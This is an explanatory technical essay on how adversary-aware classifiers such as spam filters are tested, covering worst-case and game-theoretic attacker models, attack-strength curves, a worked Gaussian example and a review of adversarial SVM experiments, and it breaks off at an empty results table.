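# Testing adversary-aware predictors on real and synthetic data

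## Predictors that expect an attacker, and the four kinds of test

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and it learns its rules from examples. An email provider collects old messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and fits a model to the labels. The theory behind this procedure assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the old ones, and spam senders break that assumption on purpose. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, recount how senders beat the early filters by breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Providers adjusted the filters, and senders found new tricks. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe senders who write message templates to get low spam scores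 from popular filters and leave the mass mailing to networks of hijacked computers.

A small change to spam messages can make a filter much less accurate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a naive Bayes filter, which weighs the evidence of each word as if words occurred independently of one another, on a public email dataset. They then added to the spam messages a single word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam that got through rose from 0.19 to 0.50.

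An adversary-aware predictor is a classifier or regression model (a model that outputs a number) trained on the assumption that someone will alter its inputs to get a better outcome. Such predictors are needed to detect card fraud, malicious software and fake reviews, and in school admissions. Data also change when no one is trying to manipulate the outcome. Standard methods can keep up with this drift, but they do not treat the change as a response to the classifier.

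Research on adversary-aware predictors starts with Dalvi and colleagues, who described filtering as a game and derived the best filter against a spammer with known costs. On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94. Once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. But the experimenters had built the adversary-aware filter around that spammer's exact costs and strategy. An email provider has to guess them, and much of the testing described below examines how much a wrong guess hurts a predictor's performance.

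### Two ways to write down an attacker

Let x be an original input, written as a list of numbers (for an email, perhaps a 1 or a 0 for each word in the vocabulary), and let y be its true label. The learner, whoever trains the predictor, picks the parameters w of a model f. The attacker replaces x with x + δ. This change takes money or effort, or makes the input less useful to the attacker. For example, a spammer gains nothing from an email that passes the filter but no longer sells the product.

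The simplest formulation lets the attacker do anything up to a fixed limit and nothing beyond it:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the budget. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change within the budget for each training example. The learner looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. How to measure size is a separate choice. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that work on images commonly limits the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), whereas for features that are either present or absent it can make more sense to limit the number of features changed (the ℓ0 norm).

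The attacker in this formula has no aim except to hurt the learner. Most real ones want something else. As Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out, a fraudster wants to maximise profit, and that is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, which is to catch spam with almost no false alarms. A learner who prepares for the worst may therefore be paying for protection against changes that nobody has a reason to make. The alternative is a game in which the attacker has costs of its own:

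$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i^*),\, y_i\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \delta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\delta}\; \big[A\big(f_w(x_i+\delta)\big) + c(\delta)\big]$$

Here, A is the attacker's own loss, which is high when the filter flags the message, and c(δ) is the cost of the change. The attacker's best response, δ*, is the change that minimizes its loss plus the cost, given the predictor. Brückner and Scheffer set the cost to half the squared length of δ, times a weight. A larger weight leads to smaller changes, so raising it has a similar effect to lowering the budget ε in the worst-case formula. Both formulas leave out the penalty that learners usually add to keep the model simple.

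An example with one feature shows how a learner can use the best response. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) mention that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, and that parents who know a school looks at this number can buy an attic full of unread books. In their model, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a family will pay for a change only if it costs less than 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books and that a book costs 0.05. A family can then profitably buy up to 39 books. If the school announces a bar of 100, every family with at least 61 books gets in. If it announces a bar of 139, exactly the families that started with at least 100 books get in, as the school wanted, though a family with 100 books now has to buy 39 more.

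The higher bar works only if the school has estimated the price of a book correctly. If a book actually costs 0.10, families can afford no more than 19, and the school rejects children from homes with 100 to 119 books. If a book costs 0.04, families can afford 49, and the school wrongly admits children from homes with 90 to 99. If nobody buys books, the school rejects every child from a home with 100 to 138, so the naive bar would have worked better.

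Game theorists call this order of moves a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment and reacts. It suits an attacker who can study the predictor. Brückner and colleagues consider it somewhat pessimistic for email, since providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters. In their model, both sides move at once. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. According to Brückner and Scheffer, playing the equilibrium is safe only if the attacker is rational and plays it too, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker has no information about the filter before acting. A spammer who sends test messages to see which ones get through violates the last condition. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), both sides draw their moves from probability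 distributions and choose only the shape of those distributions.

All these games assume that somebody knows a great deal. In the standard versions each side knows the other's costs, which Rios Insua and colleagues call unrealistic in security, where opponents hide what they can. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek had earlier criticized work that assumed the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to mount an attack. Experimenters cannot avoid such assumptions, but they can state them in a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal and knowledge and the changes the attacker can make. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim that a predictor is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also advise testers to assume an attacker who knows in full how the defence works, because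 a predictor that survives such an attacker will survive a less informed one. This is a sound way to find a lower bound on performance, but it shows little about how well the predictor will do against the attackers it actually meets.

Threat models differ most from practice in the changes they permit. A small change to a list of numbers need not correspond to anything an attacker could send. An attack is realizable if the altered input corresponds to a working object. Altered malware, for example, must still do its harm, however much of the file has changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets on the size of δ match real threats badly. They defend these budgets on the narrower grounds that a predictor that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although success against small changes does not prove anything about its performance against other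 changes.

### Attack strength and how to plot it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a predictor gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under the worst alteration allowed at a given strength. A test needs both because a robust classifier may do worse than an ordinary one when nobody attacks, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) observe in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*.

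Actual attack strength is how far the inputs are from their original form at test time. Its usual symbol is ε, or f_attack in work on the adversarial support vector machine. Assumed attack strength is how much change by attackers was assumed during training, and it is fixed once training ends. In the school example, the assumed strength is 39 books and the actual strength is whatever families can afford. An ordinary classifier has an assumed strength of zero. Miller and colleagues also measure the strength of such an attack by the amount of change, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "attack strength" to mean the number of steps or queries an attack algorithm uses, which is a measure of computing effort.

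An attack-strength curve plots performance against actual attack strength for a predictor that stays the same throughout. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it for robust accuracy as

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

where d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the predictor get x wrong, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Take ten spam messages, of which a filter catches nine, and suppose those nine need 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 added words to slip through. The curve starts at 0.9, which is the clean accuracy on these ten. It falls to 0.7 when senders may add one word and to 0.4 when they may add three, and it reaches zero at twelve.

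Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for most models. An attack algorithm searches for a change that works, but the change it finds may be larger than necessary. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a predictor look more robust than it is.

The main reason to draw full curves is that those for different predictors can cross. A predictor with a high assumed strength may start lower than an ordinary one but fall more slowly, so that it does better only at strengths beyond the crossing. A comparison at a single strength doesn't show this. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses one reference budget for each way of measuring the size of an attack. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places when size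 was measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. If the plot has one curve for each assumed strength, readers can see the loss from a wrong guess as the gap, at the actual strength, between the predictor in use and the best of the others.

### Data, attacks and the four tests

Designers usually check a classifier by cross-validation, in which they train it on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with a different part held back. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explain that this fails for a classifier under attack because the training and test data come from the same collection, which doesn't include anyone's reactions to the classifier. They recommend a what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates plausible attacks before putting the classifier to use.

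A test can use real data or synthetic data, which come from a distribution that the experimenter specified and so knows exactly. The attack can be simulated, meaning that the experimenter computes a change from an assumed attacker, or observed, meaning that real people or organisations made the change. Combining these options gives four kinds of test.

| Test | Data | Attack | Is the true distribution known? | Is the actual attack strength known? |
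|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with simulated attacks | Synthetic | Simulated | Yes | Yes, the experimenter sets it |
| Real data with simulated attacks | Real | Simulated | No | Yes, the experimenter sets it |
| Time-ordered records of real attackers | Real | Observed | No | No, at best an estimate |
| Experiments with rewarded people | Usually a task the experimenter designed | Observed | In part | Measurable, if the experimenter records inputs before and after |

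With synthetic data and simulated attacks, an experimenter can change the attacker's assumed strength, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. The weakness is that the experimenter has invented both the data and the attacks. In machine learning, "synthetic data" can also mean the output of image or text generators, which some researchers add to the training sets of robust classifiers. Such output is called generated data here. Nobody wrote down its distribution, so it offers none of the control that makes a synthetic test useful, and a classifier trained on generated images may well be tested on real ones.

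Most results that papers present as real-world evidence seem to come from real data with simulated attacks. This is a judgement, not a count, but the experiments above fit it. Dalvi and colleagues used 481 real spam messages and an optimisation procedure that added 20 words to them. Hardt and colleagues used real review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but devised a cost function to reflect roughly what a spammer loses by changing a review. To address the weakness of such a model, they also tested their classifier with more gaming and with less than it was built for. A test of this kind can show that a predictor copes with real words in their real proportions, but not whether spammers behave as the formula assumes.

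Dated records can help answer that question. Brückner and colleagues had four collections of email in chronological order, so they could train on old mail and test on what senders did later. The largest held 169,612 messages that a provider had gathered between 2007 and 2010. However, they could not control the attack, and they could learn almost nothing from even the newest training messages about how heavily to weight the attacker's costs. In the same paper, they also ran a test with a simulated attacker, which they call "semi-artificial", because they could not be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. The grid therefore sorts experiments rather than papers, so one paper can appear in more than one row.

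Experiments with paid participants are the hardest to place in the grid. The experimenter sets a task, pays participants when the predictor gives them a better outcome, and records what they change. The manipulation is real and, unlike with a spammer, the experimenter has the original input. But the incentives are as artificial as those in a simulation, and the starting data may be invented or taken from the participants' own behaviour.

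## How a synthetic test is built, with a worked example

In a test with synthetic data, the experimenter writes down the distribution of each class, decides which changes the attacker may make, and works out the best possible predictor against those changes. The experimenter then trains the methods being compared, varies one factor at a time, and repeats the procedure on fresh draws of data. Most of this is impossible with a real dataset. For example, if a filter misses 10% of the altered spam in a real dataset, some of those messages may be impossible to tell from legitimate mail, and nobody knows how many.

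### The classes and the attack

The example has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and 17 features. Feature j follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of μⱼ in class +1 or −μⱼ in class −1. Within each class, the features are independent. One strong feature has μⱼ = 1.5, and sixteen weak features each have μⱼ = 0.5. The strong feature alone gives 93% accuracy, and a single weak feature gives 69%. The sixteen weak features together give 98%, so a learner who expects no attack should use them.

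The attacker may move every feature by up to ε in either direction, which is the ℓ∞ budget from the previous section. Since the variance is 1, an ε of 0.5 is half a standard deviation.

How the experimenter measures the change matters as much as how large it is. Suppose the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for two balanced classes of this kind, the best robust classifier is then the same as the ordinary one. A wrong guess about attack strength would not change the classifier, so an experiment on wrong guesses would find no effect, solely because of the choice of norm.

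### The exact worst attack and the best rule

A linear rule predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. It is right when y(w·x) is positive, so the attacker tries to lower that number. The worst attack is easy to find because the attacker can change each feature independently. For an input from class +1, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. For class −1, the attacker does the reverse. Changing feature j lowers y(w·x) by ε|wⱼ|, and changing all the features lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

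No search algorithm is involved, so the attack-strength curve is exact. Before the attack, y(w·x) follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w. The rule survives the attack if y(w·x) was larger than ε‖w‖₁ to begin with. Its robust accuracy is therefore

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(y(w\cdot x) > \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

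where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Dobriban and colleagues derive the same expression for other ways of measuring the attack, with a different norm in place of ‖w‖₁.

The next step is to find the weights that make this fraction as large as possible. All the means in the example are positive, so negative weights cannot help, and the numerator becomes the sum of wⱼ(μⱼ − ε). A feature with a mean below ε adds a negative term, because the attacker can more than cancel what it contributes. The best weight for it is zero. For the remaining features, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μⱼ − ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This gives

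$$w_j = \max(\mu_j - \varepsilon,\, 0), \qquad R^*(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \max(\mu_j-\varepsilon,0)^2}\right)$$

The best rule shrinks every mean by ε and drops the features whose mean is no larger than ε. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues also prove the result for classes of unequal size, and credit the equal-size case to earlier work. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) contains a similar result for a related Gaussian problem, in which adversarial training can leave one feature with a positive weight and the rest with zero.

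The shrunken linear rule is optimal among all classifiers, including neural networks. To see why, suppose the attacker always subtracts the smaller of μⱼ and ε from each feature j in class +1 and adds the same amount in class −1. This produces two Gaussian classes with the shrunken means, and the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on them is R*(ε). The worst attack does at least as much damage as this fixed move, so no classifier can beat R*(ε) against it, and the shrunken linear rule attains that accuracy. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that the optimum is linear for any two Gaussian classes that share a covariance, meaning the same variances and correlations. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts the proof to unequal class sizes.

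When the optimum is known, a researcher can show how close a method comes to it, whereas on a real dataset they can at most show that one method beats another. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. These models learn a new classification task from labelled examples in their input. Because the tasks were all Gaussian, Kumano could calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on each one. Kumano proved that an adversarially trained transformer with enough layers approaches this limit on new tasks, and that a transformer trained without attacks does not.

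### Training and repetition

In the example, training means estimating the 17 means from data and shrinking them by the assumed attack strength. Dobriban and colleagues show that a learner gets the same result by minimizing the worst-case version of a simple linear loss, with the length of w fixed and no threshold.

With 100 training examples, each estimated mean is typically off by about 0.1. If the assumed strength is 0.5, the true means of the weak features equal the cut-off, so about eight of the sixteen will be kept, with small weights, and with a second sample of 100, it will be a different eight or so. The result of a single run therefore reflects both the assumed strength and chance variation in the sample. With synthetic data, the experimenter can draw a thousand samples and average the results, whereas a real dataset can be split in different ways, but all the splits come from the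 same messages.

In the table below, the learner is given the true means, as if the training set were infinite, so the results don't depend on chance. We calculated the figures for this reference from the formula for R(ε).

| Assumed strength | Actual ε = 0 | Actual ε = 0.25 | Actual ε = 0.5 | Actual ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack expected) | 0.994 | 0.939 | 0.726 | 0.097 |
| 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.783 | 0.195 |
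| 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.691 |

We can check an entry using the rule that expects no attack. Its weights equal the means, so w·μ is 1.5² + 16 × 0.5² = 6.25, ‖w‖₁ is 1.5 + 16 × 0.5 = 9.5, and ‖w‖₂ is 2.5. At an actual strength of 0.5, the fraction is (6.25 − 4.75)/2.5 = 0.6, so robust accuracy is Φ(0.6) = 0.726. For an assumed strength of 0.25, w·μ, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are 3.875, 5.25 and 1.601. For an assumed strength of 0.5, only the strong feature is left, so robust accuracy is Φ(1.5 − ε).

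### What a wrong guess costs

If the actual strength is 0.5, a learner who assumed 0.25 loses about 6 percentage points compared with the best rule, and one who assumed no attack loses about 12. At an actual strength of 1, these losses grow to about 50 and 59 points. The ordinary rule is then right less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because the attack has moved the mean of each weak feature from 0.5 to −0.5. Sixteen features that used to indicate the right class now indicate the wrong one.

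Overestimating the attack strength loses less accuracy here than underestimating it. A learner that assumes a strength of 0.5 loses 6 points when nobody attacks and 5 when the actual strength is 0.25. Raising the assumed strength from 0.5 to as high as 1.5 doesn't increase the loss, because throughout that range the rule uses only the strong feature, and rescaling a single weight does not change any prediction. This is why the bottom row is also the best possible at an actual strength of 1. Assuming a strength of 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

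Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the attack depends on the strong feature's mean. Overestimating is safer when the mean is 1.5, but lowering it to 0.6 reverses the result. A learner that prepares for an attack of 0.5 that never comes then loses 26 points, because it has discarded nearly all the evidence. A learner that prepares for no attack when the actual strength is 0.5 loses only 3, because even the best rule is then barely better than a coin flip. Neither setup is more correct, so a synthetic result about which error is worse is of little use unless the experimenter also varies the feature means.

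The attack-strength curves in the example also cross, at an ε of about 0.36. Below that value, the rule that expects no attack does better than the rule built for an ε of 0.5, and above it, it does worse.

Some of the differences are too small to see in real data. At an actual strength of 0.25, the rules for 0 and 0.25 differ in accuracy by 0.006. An accuracy near 0.94 measured on 1,000 real test messages has a standard error of about 0.008, so noise could easily hide a difference this small. In a synthetic test, the experimenter can draw a million test cases or, as here, use the formula.

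### Varying what real data hold fixed

Real datasets also come with fixed features. An experimenter can remove some photographs from a bird dataset, but can't make the birds twice as easy to tell apart without changing the backgrounds. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give this as their reason for using synthetic data in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*.

Wang and colleagues study spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land and water birds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and a classifier that relies on the background fails on the exceptions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi reported in 2022 that adversarial training can make this kind of failure worse. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when this happens and suspected that it depends on separability,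 which is how far apart the two classes are on a feature relative to the spread within each class.

They gave each input a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious one, which agrees with probability ζ. Both are Gaussian, as in the worked example. They varied ζ and the separability of each feature independently. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on unaltered data, moved every training example a small distance in the direction that hurt this classifier most, and trained a second classifier on the altered examples. Then they compared the two on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time. This design uses the attack only in training, and the test measures accuracy after a change in the population.

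With a Euclidean budget, training on altered data reduced this accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was the easier one to separate. With a per-feature budget, it often raised accuracy. Accuracy rose over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, but only if the core feature was the easier one when the correlation was very strong. Wang and colleagues derived this mathematically, then found the same pattern in simulations with two features. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step, gave the same pattern.

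The shrinkage in the worked example suggests a rough explanation, though it isn't their derivation. A per-feature attack takes the same amount from every feature, so a weaker feature loses a larger share. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, its average over a class is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times what it would be with perfect agreement, so it is usually the weaker feature. At 95% agreement the factor is 0.9, so the spurious feature is weaker only if the core feature is about as separable or more so.

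The match between theory and simulation mainly confirms that the algebra is right, because the simulated data have the same Gaussian form that the theory assumes and the classifier is linear in both. The runs with standard adversarial training are more informative because the theory does not cover that procedure. A few isolated settings with a Euclidean budget showed gains that the theory does not predict. Wang and colleagues attribute these to noise because neighbouring settings showed nothing similar. They are probably right, and more draws would settle it. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds for photographs. Wang and colleagues leave complex data to future work because separability is hard to measure there, the same obstacle that led them to use synthetic data.

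### What the construction decides in advance

The choice of distribution determines some results before anyone trains a model. In the worked example, sixteen weak features together reach 98% accuracy only because they are independent, so each adds new evidence. If they were copies of one another, all sixteen would give 69%, the same as one. Preparing for an attack of 0.5 that never came would then lower accuracy by 1 point instead of 6, because the learner would be giving up very little. Words in real emails fall between these extremes, since many of them tend to appear together.

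Variances and correlations also matter for Euclidean budgets. In Kumano's solution, the best robust weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that rises with the attacker's budget. If all features are independent with variance 1, Σ equals I, and τ rescales the weights without changing any predictions. For adversarial training to make a difference under such a budget, the experimenter has to choose a less uniform Σ or classes of unequal size.

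The example also has equally common classes, unlike many real problems, so the best threshold is zero whatever the attack. Dobriban and colleagues give a case with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a class mean of length 1 and only 20% of inputs in class +1. By their formula, the attack doubles the best threshold on the score x·μ from 0.69 to 1.39, so the ordinary rule is no longer the best robust one.

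The test is also symmetric in that both classes attack. In spam filtering, only spammers disguise their mail. If only class +1 can move, the learner can shift the threshold to compensate, as the school in the earlier example did by raising its bar. The best accuracy at an ε of 0.5 is then 0.945 instead of 0.841, because a one-sided attack of 0.5 does the same damage as a two-sided attack of 0.25. Robust accuracy from the symmetric test would therefore make a one-sided problem look much harder than it is.

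Finally, the most accurate classifier for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance is linear, which is a large part of their appeal. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* uses only linear classifiers, on the grounds that others are difficult to analyse. Small changes to the distribution can make the best classifier nonlinear. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, describe two classes on a single feature, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 9, the other with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The most accurate classifier needs two boundaries, at about 3.7 and 18.8, and assigns everything between them to the second class.

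Adding a third class makes it uncertain which robust classifier is optimal. A robust classifier can't be optimized by picking the most probable class at each point, as an ordinary one can, because an error at one point also affects every input that the attacker could move there. In an example with three Gaussian classes along a line, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of cases, Dobriban and colleagues get a lower robust error by never predicting the middle class. They find the best robust rule among those that divide the line into at most three intervals. They conjecture that it is the best of all rules, but this has not been proved in general.

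This limits what a test on two such Gaussians can show about flexible models. For the one-dimensional case, Dobriban and colleagues prove that within a broad family of classifiers, any that comes close to the best robust error must be nearly linear, and they conclude that the complexity of deep networks brings no clear benefit there. That is correct for this distribution, because no network could beat the best linear rule on it, but a linear rule would be at a disadvantage on data with a curved optimal boundary.

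## Assumed and actual attack strength on artificial and real data

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, tested one learning method on two synthetic datasets and two real ones, with the same simulated attack on all four. They trained versions of it for attackers of several strengths, then tested each against attacks weaker and stronger than the one assumed in training. The Gaussian worked example made the same comparison between ideal rules, but the rules here were learned from finite samples, including real spam.

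### Two assumed attackers

The method is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide gap on either side. It gives each input a score, w·x + b, and flags the input as malicious if the score is positive. Its hinge loss is zero for an input that is on the right side with a score of at least 1 in size, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues assume a one-sided attack, in which only malicious inputs move:

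$$\min_{w,b}\;\lambda\|w\|^2+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\max_{\delta_i}\big[1-(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big]_+ +\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\big[1+(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

Here [z]₊ is the larger of z and zero, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The inner maximum works as in the general worst-case formula. Because each feature has its own limit and the score is linear, Zhou and colleagues could rewrite this maximum as linear constraints and solve the whole task as a single convex problem.

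They tried two kinds of limit. The free-range attacker can move any feature j in either direction, up to a fraction C_f of the distance to the smallest or largest value that the feature takes:

$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\;\le\;\delta_{ij}\;\le\;C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})$$

At C_f = 0 nothing moves, and at C_f = 1 a malicious input can go anywhere in the range. The restrained attacker has a target xᵗ, a typical legitimate input, and moves each feature part of the way towards it:

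$$|\delta_{ij}|\;\le\;C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|}\right)|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|$$

The term in brackets restricts large changes, because spam that changes too much stops working as spam. Suppose a word occurs 6 times in a spam message and twice in the target. The gap is 4 and the two values add up to 8, so with C_ξ = C_δ = 1 the attacker can close half of the gap by removing two occurrences. With C_δ = 0.5 the attacker can remove three. A larger C_ξ means a stronger assumed attack, and a larger C_δ means a weaker one. The published results use the average legitimate input as the target, but random legitimate inputs gave similar results.

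Neither model includes the attacker's payoff. In a later survey, *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi explain that setting a limit instead amounts to assuming that the attacker gains whenever the learner loses, up to that limit. One of their examples, which shows how much payoffs can matter, compares three features on which legitimate objects average 1 and malicious ones average 3, 3.5 or 4, all with variance 1. Without an attack, the error rates would be about 16%, 11% and 7%. They then let an attacker rescale the feature, with a penalty of 1, 0.45 or 0 per unit of change, and let the learner retrain in response. At equilibrium the error rates are 16%, 13% and 23%. The feature that was best without an attack is now the worst, because changing it carries no penalty, while the feature with the highest penalty is about as good as before.

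### The attack used in testing

For the tests, Zhou and colleagues moved every malicious input a fixed fraction of the way towards a legitimate test input x⁻ chosen at random:

$$\delta_{ij}=f_{\text{attack}}\,(x^-_{ij}-x_{ij})$$

They made this attack different from both assumed attackers to avoid favouring their own method. This works better for the free-range model than for the restrained one, because the restrained attacker also moves towards legitimate data. It differs from this attack mainly in aiming at the average and in covering less of a large gap. The attack also does not depend on the classifier's weights, so the accuracies below do not measure worst-case robustness. A spammer who knew the weights could do more damage with the same amount of change.

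C_f is a fraction of the distance to the edge of the feature's range, while f_attack is a fraction of the distance to a legitimate input. Equal values therefore don't mean that the learner guessed the attack strength correctly. The best guess for a given attack is the value of C_f that scores highest against it.

Both artificial datasets consist of two bivariate Gaussian classes, which are well separated in one set and cluster near the boundary in the other. Results on these sets are averages over 100 runs. Spambase contains 4,601 emails with 57 features, and 39.4% of the emails are spam. Webspam contains 350,000 web pages with 254 features, which count how often single bytes (in effect, characters) occur. Zhou and colleagues held back half of each real dataset for testing. They trained on 10% of the remaining Spambase emails (about 230) and 2% of the remaining Webspam pages (3,500), and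 averaged the results over 10 runs.

The results have no error bars, but they include the ordinary SVM twice on each dataset, once beside each assumed attacker. Its two results differ by at most 0.003 on the artificial sets, up to 0.019 on Spambase and up to 0.022 on Webspam. Differences of less than about two percentage points on the real data therefore mean little.

### Guessing too low and too high

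The table shows part of the results for the free-range model.

| Assumed strength | Separated Gaussians, f_attack = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Spambase, f_attack = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.680 |
| C_f = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| C_f = 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
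| C_f = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.814 |
| C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.802 |

On the Gaussian data, geometry explains why the ordinary SVM loses accuracy. Its boundary runs roughly halfway between the classes. At f_attack = 0.5, the attack moves the centre of the malicious class about halfway too, so about half of the malicious points cross the boundary. In the separated set, all legitimate points are still classified correctly, so accuracy should be 0.75, and Zhou and colleagues measured 0.751. In the overlapping set, where the ordinary SVM's accuracy is 0.932 before the attack, the same reasoning gives 0.716, and the measured value is 0.715. At f_attack = 0.7, nearly all malicious points in the separated set have crossed the boundary.

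Training for an attack moves the boundary towards the legitimate class. With C_f = 0.5, the rule loses 0.4 points when nobody attacks and gains 43 points at f_attack = 0.7. With C_f = 0.7, the boundary moves too far, and the rule loses 12 points on unaltered data. With C_f = 0.9, the rule is no better than chance at any attack strength, including zero.

A calculation with one feature shows roughly where this collapse begins. It assumes that legitimate inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the feature's lowest allowed value is −2.3, about the 0.01 quantile that Zhou and colleagues suggest for Gaussian data. If malicious inputs average 7, a C_f of 0.75 lets the attacker move a typical one by 0.75 × 9.3, or about 7, into the middle of the legitimate class. Above that C_f, the assumed attacker can push most malicious inputs past the legitimate ones, so the learner does best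 by setting the weight to zero and giving every input the same label. If malicious inputs average only 3, which corresponds to a clean accuracy of 93%, the collapse begins at about 0.57. The measured values fit these estimates. On the separated set, the rule fails between 0.7 and 0.9. On the overlapping set, its score without an attack falls from 0.654 at C_f = 0.5 to 0.500 at 0.7. The worked example with 17 features has a similar limit at an assumed ε of 1.5, where the attacker can cancel even the strong feature.

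Performance does not collapse on Spambase, where C_f = 0.9 lowers it by only about six points when nobody attacks, from 0.881 to 0.824. A likely reason, though an inference, is that most Spambase features are frequencies of particular words, and legitimate emails often contain none of the typical spam words. An attacker who removes 90% of such a word still leaves its frequency above zero. The learner can therefore put large weights on the spam words and ignore the words that indicate legitimate mail, which the assumed attacker could add freely. The learned weights would confirm or refute this, but Zhou and colleagues do not report them.

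Accuracy does collapse on Webspam, where it is 0.606 at every attack strength for C_f = 0.7 and 0.9. A rule that labels every page as spam would have the same accuracy if 60.6% of the pages are spam. The features are counts of single characters, which occur in nearly all pages, so cutting a character's count by 70% or 90% can easily bring a spam page's count below those of legitimate pages.

### Does the best guess carry over?

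For each dataset and attack strength, the next table gives the free-range setting with the highest accuracy. The brackets contain that setting's accuracy, followed by the ordinary SVM's.

| f_attack | Separated Gaussians | Overlapping Gaussians | Spambase | Webspam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
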